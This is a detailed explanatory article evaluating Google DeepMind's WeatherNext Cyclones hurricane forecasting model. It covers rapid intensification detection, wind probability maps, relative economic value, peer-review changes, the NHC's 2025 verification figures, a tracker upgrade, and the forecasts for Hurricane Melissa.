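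This explains why a coarse model can predict intensity at all, but not why it should do better than HAFS. Averaging is probably part of the reason. The details of a storm's core may also be hard to predict more than a day or two ahead. If so, simulating them in full would improve the forecast little and add errors that a model avoids by learning the typical outcome. A fine grid should then help most in the first day or so, and for storms whose cores change suddenly. The published averages can't be used to test this because they combine storms of every kind.

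No one has reported which inputs the network relies on. Researchers could test this by removing the sea surface temperature, for example, or blurring the weather close to the storm, and measuring how much worse the forecasts get. Google DeepMind says the results surprised scientists and invites others to help explain them.

*WeatherNext 3* describes the company's next model, which predicts surface weather on a grid of 0.1 degrees, about 11 km. Because that model also uses recent satellite data, comparing it with its predecessors can't isolate the effect of the finer grid.

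## Predicting rapid intensification and the odds of damaging winds

Average intensity errors are a poor guide to how well a model forecasts the storms that forecasters fear most, those that strengthen suddenly. Rapid intensification is a rise in maximum wind of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. A tropical storm with 60-knot winds on Monday evening can become a 90-knot hurricane by Tuesday evening, when people in its path may no longer have time to leave. Only about 5% of 24-hour changes in maximum wind are this large, but Gomez and colleagues note that rapid intensification is frequent among the most destructive storms.

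Rapid intensification is hard to forecast because the storm's surroundings interact with changes in its core, such as those in the ring of thunderstorms around the eye, so a small error in either can change the outcome. Even a forecast that gets the size of the increase in wind speed right can be 20 or 30 knots too low for a time if it predicts the increase half a day late.

*Operational Forecasting of Tropical Cyclone Rapid Intensification at the National Hurricane Center* concludes that, from 1991 to about 2015, none of the models that gave NHC forecasters a single forecast was useful for predicting rapid intensification. Each caught very few events, raised mostly false alarms, or did both.

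### Turning 50 forecasts into a yes or no

The ensemble mean does well on average intensity error but is a poor guide to sudden changes. Suppose every ensemble member has the storm strengthening by 40 knots in a single day, but a third of them have it happen on Monday, a third on Tuesday and a third on Wednesday. The mean then rises by only about 13 knots a day, which is too slow to count as rapid intensification even though the storm intensifies rapidly in every member.

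Alet and colleagues therefore count the members that show rapid intensification. If 15 of the 50 show a rise of at least 30 knots, the forecast probability is 30 per cent. A forecaster who needs a yes-or-no answer has to choose what share of members is enough for a yes. The table shows the effect of this choice on 200 invented forecasts, ten of which were followed by rapid intensification.

| Share of members required | Events caught | False alarms | Detection rate | Success rate | Critical success index |
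|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 24 | 80% | 25% | 0.24 |
| 30% | 6 | 6 | 60% | 50% | 0.38 |
| 60% | 3 | 1 | 30% | 75% | 0.27 |

The detection rate is the share of real events that the forecast caught, and the success rate is the share of alarms that were correct. The critical success index combines the two by dividing the events caught by the total of events caught, events missed and false alarms. It leaves out the many cases where no event was forecast and none happened. The best threshold for raising an alarm depends on the user, and is lower the more harm a missed event would do compared with a false alarm.

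### How often the model catches rapid intensification

The single HAFS forecast has one detection rate and one success rate, while WeatherNext Cyclones has a pair for every threshold, forming a curve. Alet and colleagues report that in the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, WeatherNext Cyclones often had a higher success rate than leading operational models at the same detection rate, so it often raised fewer false alarms for the same number of events caught.

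That wording came out of the peer review. A referee had struggled to see any improvement over the high-resolution physics-based models in the original chart and suggested showing fewer thresholds. The authors kept them all, to avoid seeming to pick the flattering ones, and explained the chart better. "Often" is also a weaker claim than "always", and the ensemble has the advantage that its threshold can be varied. A fuller comparison would vary the threshold for HAFS too, for example by treating a predicted rise of 25 knots as an alarm.

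The test covers only the first 24 hours of each forecast, as in the NHC's procedure. The referee pointed out that forecasters also evaluate rapid intensification at longer lead times. The result therefore applies to warnings for the coming day and doesn't show that the model can identify a dangerous storm three days ahead.

Gomez and colleagues report rates for storms in 2023 from a benchmark that includes FNV3P2, a version of Google DeepMind's cyclone model that may differ from the one in the *Nature* study. When an alert required at least 30 per cent of ensemble members to predict rapid intensification, FNV3P2 detected 48.9 per cent of events, and 42.7 per cent of its alerts were false. That amounts to about 36 false alarms for every 100 events, and a critical success index of roughly 0.36. GenCast detected 6.1 per cent of events at the same threshold, and the American and European physics-based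 ensembles detected less than 1 per cent each. The models were tested on different samples of storms, which makes the exact gaps uncertain but doesn't explain gaps this large. Models whose winds are too weak because of a coarse grid will rarely predict a 30-knot rise.

Against stronger competition the lead disappears. *AIFS-TC* (2026), a paper on the ECMWF's add-on for correcting intensity, compares average wind errors in cases of rapid intensification:

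| Forecast | Average wind error |
|---|---|
| ECMWF's AI model, uncorrected | 71.1 knots |
| Google DeepMind's model (FNV3) | 23.8 knots |
| ECMWF's AI model with the add-on | 20.9 knots |
| NHC official forecast | 20.1 knots |

The add-on's results are statistically indistinguishable from both Google DeepMind's and the NHC's. All four forecasts underestimate the winds on average. Some of this bias comes from choosing cases by their outcome. If a forecast correctly gives storms an even chance of strengthening rapidly, the forecast's average wind will look too low in the half of cases where they do. The model can also overestimate winds, as it did by roughly 25 knots for Typhoon Fung-Wong, which peaked near 115 knots.

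Human forecasters also did better than the models in live forecasts of rapid intensification during the 2025 Atlantic season. Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025) found in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* that the official forecast had a higher detection rate and critical success index than any model available in real time. Google DeepMind's ensemble mean scored about the same as HWRF. The season had only 23 episodes of rapid intensification, about 10 per cent of all forecasts, according to *Forecast Verification Report* by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026). The comparison used the ensemble mean, which smooths out sudden changes, so it doesn't test the method of counting members. The forecasters could also see the AI model's output, which may explain some of their success.

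### From member tracks to a map of wind probabilities

Most people need to know whether damaging winds will reach them, which depends on a storm's path, strength and size. Each ensemble member predicts all three. To find where a member predicts winds of at least 34 knots, the software marks the area within the predicted radius of the storm's predicted centre in each of the four quadrants.

If one member places the storm 150 km south-west of a town, the town is in the storm's north-east quadrant. The member predicts 34-knot winds in the town if the 34-knot radius in that quadrant is 200 km, but not if it is 120 km. If 20 of the 50 members predict 34-knot winds there, the probability is 40 per cent. Repeating the count for every point gives a probability map, and using the 50- and 64-knot radii gives two more.

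There are two kinds of map: instantaneous maps, which give the chance of such winds at one time, and cumulative maps, which give the chance that they arrive at any time during the forecast period. Someone deciding whether to board up a house usually wants to know the cumulative chance. For cumulative maps, the software fills in the storm's position between the six-hourly steps. Otherwise, the map could miss a town that a small area of 64-knot winds crosses between steps, since a storm moving at 30 km/h travels 180 km in six hours.

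The forecast for Hurricane Milton showed all of Florida at risk of tropical-storm-force winds, but only a narrow band at risk of hurricane-force winds. A referee pointed out that only the narrow band was evidence that the members agreed on the storm's path, and the authors changed the text accordingly.

Alet and colleagues scored the forecast maps against maps of what happened, which they built from the best-track wind radii. Where a radius was missing and they couldn't infer that it was zero, they left out the area that the winds might have reached. They assumed that 34-knot winds could reach up to 1,500 km from the storm's centre and 64-knot winds up to 600 km, slightly farther than the largest radii recorded since 1980. A point in that area still counted as hit if a known radius from another quadrant or another storm covered it.

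### Whether 30 per cent means 30 per cent

Probabilities are reliable if events happen as often as the forecasts imply. To check this, the researchers sorted the forecasts by probability into bins 10 percentage points wide and compared the average probability in each bin with how often the event occurred. For example, if the model gave 34-knot winds a 30 per cent chance but they occurred in only 15 per cent of those cases, it would be overstating the risk.

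The supplement reports that WeatherNext Cyclones' wind probabilities, like its track probabilities, were more reliable than those of ENS for both kinds of map. HAFS has no member probabilities, so it could not be checked in this way. For rapid intensification, the small Mini version gave less reliable probabilities than the full model. The authors attribute this to too much spread in Mini's forecasts at short lead times.

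An independent test was less favourable. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three AI ensembles, including FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones and found that they improved on earlier forecasts in several respects but still had biases in intensity and errors in calibration. The paper cites the 2025 FGN preprint, which describes the weather-only model. If it tested that version, FGN's intensities came from the coarse weather fields, and the criticism may not apply to the storm maps.

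A forecast can be reliable without being useful. If hurricane winds strike a town on 1 per cent of days in the season, a forecast of 1 per cent every day is perfectly reliable, but it doesn't help people tell which days are more dangerous.

### What a forecast is worth to someone who must act

Relative economic value directly measures how useful a forecast is. Suppose a business can protect itself from a storm at a cost of 1, but loses 20 if damaging winds arrive while it is unprotected. If the probability of such winds is p, doing nothing costs 20p on average, so protection is cheaper when p exceeds 1/20, or 5 per cent. This threshold for acting, the cost of protection divided by the loss, is called the cost-loss ratio.

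Suppose the business faces this decision 1,000 times, and damaging winds arrive 20 times. If it follows a hypothetical forecast, it acts 60 times, including 16 of the 20 times that damaging winds arrive.

| Strategy | Times protected | Unprotected losses | Total expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| always protect | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| never protect | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| follow the forecast | 60 | 4 | 140 |
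| follow a perfect forecast | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Without a forecast, the best the business can do is never protect itself, at an expense of 400. The value of the forecast is the share of the possible saving that it achieves:

relative economic value = (400 − 140) / (400 − 20) ≈ 0.68

A forecast's value depends on the user. A business that loses only 2 when unprotected would be worse off acting on the same forecast, because the 44 false alarms would cost more than the 16 successes saved. Alet and colleagues therefore calculated the value for cost-loss ratios from 0.001 to 1.

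They also tried every possible probability threshold and reported the highest value, rather than assuming that users act at the probability equal to their cost-loss ratio. This makes every model look better. A model that always overstated the risk by half could still get a top score, because the best threshold would correct for it. A real user has to choose a threshold before the storm, so the published values are upper limits, and the reliability tests are needed to judge how close a user could come to them.

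The supplement compares the value of the AI model's cumulative maps with that of ENS at 3, 5, 7 and 10 days ahead, for tracks and for all three wind speeds. It reports that WeatherNext Cyclones "provides substantial value compared to ENS on many lead times" and describes the overall improvement as significant. The significance tests cover each lead time, wind speed and cost-loss ratio separately, for both instantaneous and cumulative maps, so a significant result at one cost-loss ratio doesn't establish a benefit for every user. The tests account for the tendency of forecasts made close together to succeed or fail together. The tests at 7 and 10 days use fewer forecasts because two of the four daily ENS runs stop after 6.25 days.

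The advantage on 64-knot winds is probably largely due to the weak winds in ENS. Choosing the best threshold can compensate when too few members reach 64 knots, but not when none do.

### What 1,000 members add

If an event has a 1 per cent chance, each member has a 99 per cent chance of not showing it. The chance that none of 50 members shows it is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60 per cent. This assumes that the members are independent and that the model's odds are correct.

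| For an event with a 1% chance | 50 members | 1,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| chance that no member shows it | about 60% | about 0.004% |
| members that usually show it | 0 or 1 | 7 to 13 |
| probability usually forecast | 0% or 2% | 0.7% to 1.3% |

The small ensemble therefore tends to forecast either no risk or twice the true risk. This hardly affects the business that acts at 5 per cent, but it matters a great deal to someone with a cheap precaution against an enormous loss, such as a hospital deciding whether to test its backup generators. With a cost-loss ratio of 0.001, the hospital should act when the probability reaches 0.1 per cent. If all 50 members miss a 1 per cent event, the forecast gives the hospital no reason to act, although the real risk is ten times its threshold.

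The first draft of the paper gave a figure for this benefit. In the *Peer Review File*, a referee asked Alet and colleagues to spell out that it rose from 0.5 with 50 members to 0.7 with 1,000. The referee didn't name the quantity, but it was almost certainly relative economic value. If so, the larger ensemble achieved 70 per cent of the possible saving, and the smaller one 50 per cent. The researchers replied that they had simplified the passage, which now says that at a cost-loss ratio of 0.001, 1,000 members provide more value seven days ahead than 50 members do five days ahead.

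Two extra days is a large gain, but it applies to users with very low cost-loss ratios. It is measured against the model's own smaller ensemble and is separate from the gain of about a day over physics-based models.

Google DeepMind cites rapid intensification as a rare event that 1,000 ensemble members can capture, but 50 are often enough. If a storm has a 5 per cent chance of intensifying rapidly, there is only about an 8 per cent chance that none of 50 independent members will show it. The extra members help more with rarer outcomes, such as a weak hurricane reaching Category 5 (winds of at least 137 knots) just before it strikes a particular island.

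### Storms that have not yet formed

A ten-day forecast has to include storms that haven't formed yet. It estimates the probability that a storm will form as the share of ensemble members in which the tracker starts a new track from a new bump in the existence map.

The first draft said that the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis", or storm formation. A referee considered this claim risky because researchers don't agree on exactly when a disturbance becomes a tropical cyclone. The referee asked the authors to state their definition, explain how a bump in the map becomes a formation event, and provide at least one test. A simple test could measure errors in time and place and count hits and misses, ideally for each ocean basin.

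The authors removed the claim and explained in the methods that the existence map stands in for storm activity and formation. They didn't supply the test, saying that formation records are noisy and that the wind and track maps provide indirect evidence. They told the referee they expected the model to do "much better than ENS", because it learns from the best-track record's criteria for what counts as a storm, while ENS produces too many storms.

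The indirect evidence is weak because the scores for those maps combine new storms with existing ones. A model could score well overall by forecasting existing storms accurately, even if it often missed new ones.

Forecasts of tropical cyclone formation can be tested even when the exact moment of formation is uncertain. The NHC publishes the probability that each disturbance will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven, and checks these forecasts every year. It dates a storm's formation to its first appearance as a tropical cyclone in the best track. For the Atlantic in 2025, Cangialosi and colleagues scored 664 such forecasts. The two-day probabilities were generally reliable, though slightly too low between 70 and 90 per cent, and the seven-day ones were too low between 10 and 30 per cent. Over a seven-day window, an error of several hours in the recorded time of formation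 would rarely change the result. The AI model's probabilities could be checked in the same way.

According to the authors, some NHC forecasters who didn't work on the paper asked that future versions not rely on the centre's live judgement of whether a storm exists. They want to use the model as an independent check on whether one has formed, which they can't do if it relies on their judgement.

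## The 2025 season at the US National Hurricane Center

On 12 June 2025, Google DeepMind began publishing live forecasts from WeatherNext Cyclones on Weather Lab, a public website. Alet and colleagues report that forecasters at the NHC and the UK Met Office used them in real time during the season. Google's engineers had worked closely with the NHC and CIRA to develop the model, Michigan Public (2025) reported. But it was still something of an unknown to meteorologists in general when it launched, Berger (2025) wrote in the Ars Technica article *Google’s AI model just nailed the forecast for the strongest Atlantic storm*.

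### From experiment to guidance

Wallace Hogsett told the National Weather Service that the NHC spent 2024 and 2025 learning how AI models behave and building trust in them. In 2025 it first checked the models' forecasts with its partners. As forecasters gained experience during the season, they started to consult the models when preparing official forecasts. Besides Google DeepMind's model, they had AI models from the ECMWF and from NOAA, the US agency that the NHC belongs to.

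The 2025 season was the first in which the NHC used AI weather models in real-time operations. In their preview of the season's results, Cangialosi and colleagues called Google DeepMind's model "very useful", but added that some AI systems, which they don't name, didn't always arrive in time for routine use. The Google model missed the start of the season, so the NHC's comparison of models leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five in the eastern Pacific.

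Forecasters could view the model's 50 individual forecasts or their average, which was available in an early version that fit the forecasters' schedule. For Tropical Storm Gabrielle in September, an experimental NHC display plotted Google DeepMind's ensemble with one from NOAA's own AI model.

### Who decides the official forecast

Every six hours, NHC forecasters predict each storm's position and peak wind at eight times between 12 hours and five days ahead. They use models as guidance but decide the forecast themselves. Asked whether AI would replace them, Hogsett answered with "a resounding 'no'", because someone has to understand each tool's weaknesses and turn a growing amount of output into one clear message. Forecasters also want to know why a model produced its result, and researchers are still working on how to explain the results of AI models.

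Forecasters have a practical reason not to copy whichever model has recently done best, because emergency managers find it hard to plan around a forecast that swings back and forth. The NHC therefore measures consistency as well as accuracy. Cangialosi and colleagues found that its four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts between 2023 and 2025 changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the US, ECMWF and UK global models. Their comparison doesn't include Google DeepMind's model. *Fernand’s finale, Erin’s warm Europe, an AI modeling W*, a post on the hurricane blog The Eyewall, says that AI models also tend to give stable tracks, particularly in the first three days, but calls this an anecdotal impression.

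The AI forecasts influenced the official ones in 2025. Cangialosi and colleagues write that AI ensembles, along with better regional models, made forecasters more confident about predicting large increases in a storm's strength. Comparing the errors of the official forecast and the AI model therefore shows whether forecasters would have done better by following the model alone, but not how well they would have done without it.

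### Hurricane Erin

Hurricane Erin reached Category 5 in August 2025. It was the model's most important high-profile test up to then, according to Local 10's *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025). heise online's *Well predicted* reported that the model had the best track and intensity forecasts in the first 72 hours, based on data compiled by James Franklin, a retired head of the NHC's forecasters.

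Erin was not a very demanding test of track forecasts, though. The Eyewall noted little doubt about the storm's path over the next five days, apart from exactly when and where it would turn. It also warned that a model can perform well on average over a storm's lifetime without being useful when a forecaster has to make a decision.

Other models also forecast Erin well. The Eyewall's *2025 Atlantic Hurricane Season in review* lists Google DeepMind's model, HAFS and one of the NHC's consensus forecasts as the best on track. For intensity, it credits the AI model, the consensus forecasts and HMON, an older US hurricane model. NOAA published its own account of HAFS's accuracy on the storm. Erin therefore showed that the AI model could compete with the best guidance in live use, but judging whether it was better would take a full season.

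### Track errors over the season

The NHC's own verification, which Cangialosi and colleagues published in March 2026, has the most complete figures. They scored early forecasts and, within each comparison, used the same cases for every model. The table shows their average track errors, converted from nautical miles to kilometres.

| Track error in km | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
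|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 49 | 123 | 321 | 51 | 84 | 162 |
| NHC official forecast | 58 | 151 | 312 | 51 | 97 | 207 |
| Weighted consensus (HCCA) | 58 | 162 | 301 | 49 | 106 | 225 |
| Standard track consensus | 67 | 183 | 351 | 50 | 120 | 238 |
| ECMWF single forecast | 70 | 190 | 323 | 65 | 131 | 252 |
| HAFS, version A | 84 | 198 | 334 | 61 | 158 | 302 |
| US global model (GFS) | 85 | 238 | 671 | 56 | 145 | 295 |
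| Forecasts scored | 170 | 103 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

ENS is missing because the NHC's tables contain only the ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. In 2023 and 2024 the ENS average was no better than that forecast until 3.5 days ahead, so the single forecast is a reasonable substitute at one to three days, though ENS might have done better at five.

In the Atlantic, the AI model beat the official forecast at every lead time up to four days. Its errors were 16 to 18 per cent smaller at 36, 48 and 72 hours. That range matters because the NHC issues coastal watches about 48 hours before dangerous winds are due, and warnings about 36 hours before. At five days the official forecast's error was 9 km smaller, but so small a difference means very little over 59 forecasts, all from the few storms that lasted long enough.

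In the eastern Pacific, the model's lead over the official forecast appeared at longer range and grew larger. The two were level at one day, but the model's error was 27 per cent smaller at four days and 22 per cent smaller at five. NHC forecasters also had one of their best seasons there, with record accuracy from one to five days ahead.

These live results roughly support the claim that the model is a day ahead, although the gain varied a great deal between the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. In the Atlantic, its three-day error of 123 km was almost the same as the ECMWF forecast's two-day error of 121 km. Interpolation between the published lead times gives a gain over the ECMWF of about 21 hours for a two-day forecast and 15 hours for a four-day forecast, but almost none at five days. In the eastern Pacific, the gain was between 34 and 43 hours for forecasts of three to five days.

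The model's three-day Atlantic forecast was about as accurate as an official forecast for 63 hours ahead, a gain of 9 hours, which is smaller than its gain over a single model. This fits the expectation that forecasters who already combine several models have less to gain than the single-model comparison suggests.

The official forecast has usually beaten every individual model. Its track forecasts did not beat every model in 2025, at least over most of the five-day range, but one season is not enough to conclude that the pattern has ended.

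### Intensity errors over the season

The intensity results are more mixed. The last row before the forecast counts is the simple statistical baseline that defines zero skill.

| Intensity error in knots | Atlantic, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days | Eastern Pacific, 1 day | 3 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext Cyclones | 9.4 | 14.6 | 21.9 | 8.6 | 12.9 | 16.7 |
| NHC official forecast | 9.3 | 14.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 14.2 |
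| Weighted consensus (HCCA) | 9.2 | 17.7 | 21.3 | 7.2 | 11.3 | 14.1 |
| Standard intensity consensus | 9.6 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 8.6 | 12.0 | 14.3 |
| HAFS, version A | 10.7 | 16.2 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 12.0 |
| US global model (GFS) | 12.8 | 25.8 | 32.2 | 11.4 | 17.1 | 18.5 |
| ECMWF single forecast | 14.8 | 29.6 | 35.3 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 26.0 |
| Statistical baseline | 13.7 | 31.0 | 37.3 | 11.7 | 19.3 | 24.3 |
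| Forecasts scored | 174 | 104 | 59 | 157 | 87 | 49 |

The 2025 Atlantic storms were unusually hard to predict. Three of them reached Category 5, and the baseline's errors were up to 90 per cent larger than their average over the previous five years. An average error of 14.6 knots at three days therefore doesn't mean that the model had got worse since 2023 and 2024, when its error was around 11. The NHC allows for such differences by calculating skill:

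skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For Atlantic forecasts two days ahead, the baseline's average error was 22.9 knots and the AI model's was 12.3 knots, so the model's skill was 46 per cent. The official forecast had an average error of 13.1 knots and a skill of 43 per cent. The ECMWF forecast's average error was 24.3 knots, larger than the baseline's, so its skill was −6 per cent.

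Cangialosi and colleagues rate Google DeepMind's model as the best intensity model in the Atlantic, with about the same skill as the official forecast. It had a lead-time advantage over HAFS of roughly 31 hours for a three-day forecast, but none at five days.

In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast beat the AI model at every lead time. The AI model was the best individual model up to two days ahead, but the regional hurricane models had smaller errors after that. At four days, version A of HAFS had an average error of 13.1 knots, compared with 15.9 for the AI model, and at five days the gap was almost 5 knots. There were only 49 forecasts at five days, so a few storms could account for much of the difference. Still, this is the clearest case in the live record of a physics-based model outperforming the AI model.

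In November 2025, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) cited preliminary figures from Franklin and called Google DeepMind's model the best on both track and intensity in both oceans. In June 2026, Local 10 wrote that it "ran circles around all other models in 2025". The NHC's final figures support these claims for tracks and partly for Atlantic intensity, but not for eastern Pacific intensity beyond two days.

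### The tracker upgrade of 25 September

For more than half the season, the live forecasts contained a fault that came from the tracker, not the neural network. The tracker extracts the storm's properties from the network's maps.

The original tracker took a weighted average over the area where the network predicted the storm might be. Suppose the map gives a 34-knot wind radius of 200 km for a storm centred at one point and 160 km for one centred nearby. The original tracker would return a value between the two, even if the predicted centre was at the first point. Alet and colleagues explain that this smoothed the wind radii, which the network predicts for a precise centre.

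The tracker that Google DeepMind released on 25 September 2025 reads the values at the predicted centre, blending only the grid points immediately around it. It also discards candidate positions that would make the track jump. The new tracker noticeably improved the intensity forecasts and greatly improved the wind radii. The authors told a referee in the *Peer Review File* that tracks stayed much the same. The network did not change, so its maps already contained the correct information.

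The upgrade complicates any statement about how well the model did in 2025. The supplement therefore scores three versions, all using the same network:

| Version | Tracker | What its scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | old tracker all season | the model without the upgrade |
| Upgraded | new tracker all season | the model described in *Nature* |
| Real-time | old until 25 September, then new | what forecasters received |

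The NHC's figures cover the forecasts as issued in real time. Forecasts for Erin used the old tracker, and those for Hurricane Melissa, in October, used the new one. The upgraded model would therefore probably have had smaller intensity errors than the NHC reported. The upgrade might also have narrowed the gap with HAFS in the eastern Pacific, but the NHC didn't rescore the season with the new tracker.

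Scores for the upgraded version have a different weakness. Its forecasts for storms before 25 September are reconstructions, and the developers could already have seen what those storms did when they changed the tracker. The risk is small because they were correcting an obvious fault and did not change the network, but those forecasts are not strictly a live test. The NHC's verification gives no size errors for the AI model, so the evidence for the upgrade's largest benefit, better wind radii forecasts, comes from the developers.

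### Why the paper's 2025 test covers two ocean basins

Weather Lab published forecasts for the whole world in 2025, but Alet and colleagues scored that year's forecasts only in the North Atlantic and eastern Pacific. Their scoring rules require a reliable record of when each storm formed, changed type and dissipated. When they revised the paper, those classifications were not yet final in the worldwide archive outside the NHC's two basins. The US estimates of position, wind and size for other oceans were also provisional and less reliable.

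The authors also limited the 2025 test to single-value errors, such as the distance between the predicted and observed centres. They did not repeat the tests of wind probabilities and economic value that they ran for 2023 and 2024. The published live results therefore cover a smaller area and fewer kinds of forecast than the earlier ones. No referee had asked for 2025 results. The authors added them, outside the main text, to strengthen the case for practical use, which the journal's editor had highlighted.

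### Adding the model to the consensus

Forecasters use averages of several models, so Alet and colleagues also tested whether the AI model improves those averages. They added the mean of its 50 forecasts, as one more model, to the NHC's track consensus and its intensity consensus. A referee described the improvement in both as great. The authors originally wrote that the enlarged intensity consensus beat the existing one up to six days ahead, but they corrected this after the referee noticed that the chart supported it only up to five.

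The researchers used a weighted average, so some models could count more than others. Another referee asked what data they had used to set the weights and whether the weights varied with lead time or ocean, and the authors added details to the paper. This matters because weights chosen to suit the test storms would make any combination look better than it would be in practice.

It may seem odd to average a good model with worse ones. But if one model predicts a wind 10 knots too low and another predicts it 14 knots too high, their average is only 2 knots too high. The benefit depends on how often the errors differ in this way. Suppose the better model has a typical error of a, the worse one has a typical error of b, and neither is consistently too high or too low. If r is the correlation between their errors and w is the better model's share of the average, then:

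(typical error of the average)² = w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

Including the worse model with the right weight reduces the error whenever r is less than a/b. For typical errors of 10 and 14 knots, the correlation must be below about 0.71.

| Correlation between the errors | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.6 knots | 8.1 knots |
| 0.3 | 9.7 knots | 9.2 knots |
| 0.8 | 11.4 knots | 10 knots, using only the better model |

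A physics-based model can therefore help an AI-based forecast even if it is less accurate, provided it makes different mistakes. But WeatherNext Cyclones and the ECMWF's physics-based model both start from ECMWF analyses, so an error in the analysis can push both forecasts in the same direction.

The last row of the table shows the risk of an equal average, which is less accurate than the best forecast if the models' errors are too similar or one model is far better than the rest. In the 2025 Atlantic track forecasts, Google DeepMind's model was more accurate than both consensus forecasts in the table at every lead time up to four days. A consensus that gave it more weight might have done better still, but methods such as HCCA set their weights from past performance, and a new model has little past performance to use. The NHC planned to review which models go into its consensus forecasts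 before the 2026 season.

### How independent the verification is

Much of the evidence about 2025 comes from people who also worked on the *Nature* paper. John Cangialosi and Jonathan Martinez co-wrote both the paper and the NHC's verification, which had four authors. Michigan Public, Local 10 and heise online all relied on charts by Franklin, another co-author of the paper, so their stories do not independently confirm his figures.

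There are still good reasons to trust the NHC's figures. The centre has scored forecasts by much the same rules for years, and it applied them to the model as it ran live. Its staff also had no obvious reason to exaggerate the most striking result, that an outside model had beaten the NHC's own track forecasts. The NHC compiles the best tracks used for scoring, but small judgements about a storm's position couldn't have produced that result. Specialists would have had to misplace the storms by at least 14 km on average, always in the model's favour, to create its 28 km lead over the official forecast three days ahead in the Atlantic.

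Fully separate checks exist, but they cover less. The anonymous referee evaluated the live forecasts but gave no figures, and the ECMWF, which develops competing models, made its own comparison. Both support the finding that the model predicts intensity well, though the ECMWF's own AI model did about equally well once its intensity forecasts were corrected.

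## Hurricane Melissa, October 2025

Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, which tied the record for an Atlantic landfall. Google DeepMind writes that its model "helped the NHC to make a historic forecast" by predicting the storm's rapid intensification and its landfall in Jamaica. Readers can check this claim against the numbered discussions that the NHC published every six hours during the storm, in which forecasters explained their forecasts and named the guidance they used. The forecasters call WeatherNext Cyclones the Google DeepMind ensemble.

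### Why Melissa was hard to predict

The storm formed on 21 October in the central Caribbean, about 500 km south of Haiti's capital, and then almost stopped, drifting for days at 2 or 3 knots, about walking pace. The forecaster Philippe Papin explained in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 10* (2025) that two ridges, or areas of high pressure aloft, were pushing the storm in opposite directions.

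The surrounding winds were steering the storm so weakly that changes inside it could move its centre just as much. Wind shear, a change in the wind with height, had pushed the thunderstorms to one side, and new centres kept forming near them. On 24 October an aircraft found the centre well to the east-south-east of where it had been the night before. Papin wrote in Discussion Number 13 that he couldn't tell how much of this shift was real movement and how much was a new centre forming.

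The storm's path also depended on its structure. A tall, upright storm responds to winds high in the atmosphere, which would have carried Melissa north-east. A shallow or tilted storm follows the lower winds, which favoured a more westerly path. On 22 October, some reliable models forecast a turn towards Haiti or Cuba and others forecast a track south of Jamaica, largely because they differed in how upright they made the storm. The forecaster on duty called the track "extremely uncertain" in Discussion Number 4.

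Forecasters expected a ridge of high pressure to build to the north and push Melissa west. A trough of low pressure crossing the south-eastern United States would then break the ridge, and the storm would turn sharply north-east. Where it made landfall depended on when it turned. A storm moving at 4 knots covers nearly 180 km in a day, and Jamaica is about 235 km long, so turning a day early would shift landfall by most of the island's length.

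The ocean was also warm enough for Melissa to strengthen very quickly once the shear eased. The sea surface was 30–31°C, and according to Discussion Number 17 the water held more heat than anywhere else in the Atlantic. This deep warmth limited the cooling that a slow storm usually causes by stirring up the water. WeatherNext Cyclones has no data from below the surface, so it could have accounted for the deep warmth only indirectly, for example by learning how earlier storms behaved in the same part of the Caribbean.

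### From tropical storm to Category 5

In its first discussion, at 15:00 UTC on 21 October, the NHC put Melissa's winds at 45 knots and expected strengthening to be "slow and steady, not rapid". It forecast winds of only 70 knots after five days. The GFS (the main US global model) and HWRF (an older regional model) predicted that the storm would move north-east. The NHC noted that most members of the US, ECMWF and Google DeepMind ensembles kept it in the Caribbean instead, which turned out to be right.

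The official forecast changed greatly the next day, when Papin predicted in Discussion Number 6 that winds would reach 70 knots after three days, 100 after four and 115 after five. The rise between the third and fourth days was just large enough to count as rapid intensification. Lowry (2025), in *Melissa Forecast to Rapidly Strengthen into a Major Hurricane this Weekend*, cites statistics from the meteorologist Tomer Burg showing that the NHC had never before explicitly forecast rapid intensification three to four days ahead.

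The table shows the forecasts from then on, taken from the discussions issued at 21:00 UTC each day (Numbers 6, 10, 14, 18 and 22). Category 3 begins at 96 knots, Category 4 at 113 and Category 5 at 137.

| Date | Hours to landfall | Wind at the time | Google DeepMind's 50 members | Regional physics-based models | Highest wind in the NHC forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 October | 140 | 45 knots | not cited for intensity | HAFS and HMON stronger than the NHC | 115 knots |
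| 23 October | 116 | 40 knots | all reach Category 3 or higher | some stronger than the NHC | 125 knots |
| 24 October | 92 | 55 knots | most reach Category 5 | HAFS reaches Category 5 in some runs | 135 knots |
| 25 October | 68 | 80 knots | about 40 reach Category 5 | all reach Category 4, HAFS-A Category 5 | 140 knots |
| 26 October | 44 | 125 knots | 48 reach Category 5 | HAFS-B lands as Category 5 | 140 knots |

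On 23 October the model forecasts still differed on which side of Jamaica the storm would pass. In the morning, the ECMWF track passed south of the island, the Google DeepMind mean track crossed it, and the HMON track passed north, according to Discussion Number 9. By the evening, the Google DeepMind mean had shifted from the north-eastern edge of the guidance to the south-western edge, close to the ECMWF forecast, while both versions of HAFS had moved further north and east.

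A few hours later, the forecasts fell into two main groups, according to Discussion Number 11. The GFS and HAFS tracks passed east of Jamaica. The tracks from the ECMWF, UK and Canadian models, the weighted consensus (HCCA) and the Google DeepMind model passed south of the island, then turned north near or beyond its western end. The NHC chose the western path, which was close to Melissa's actual track.

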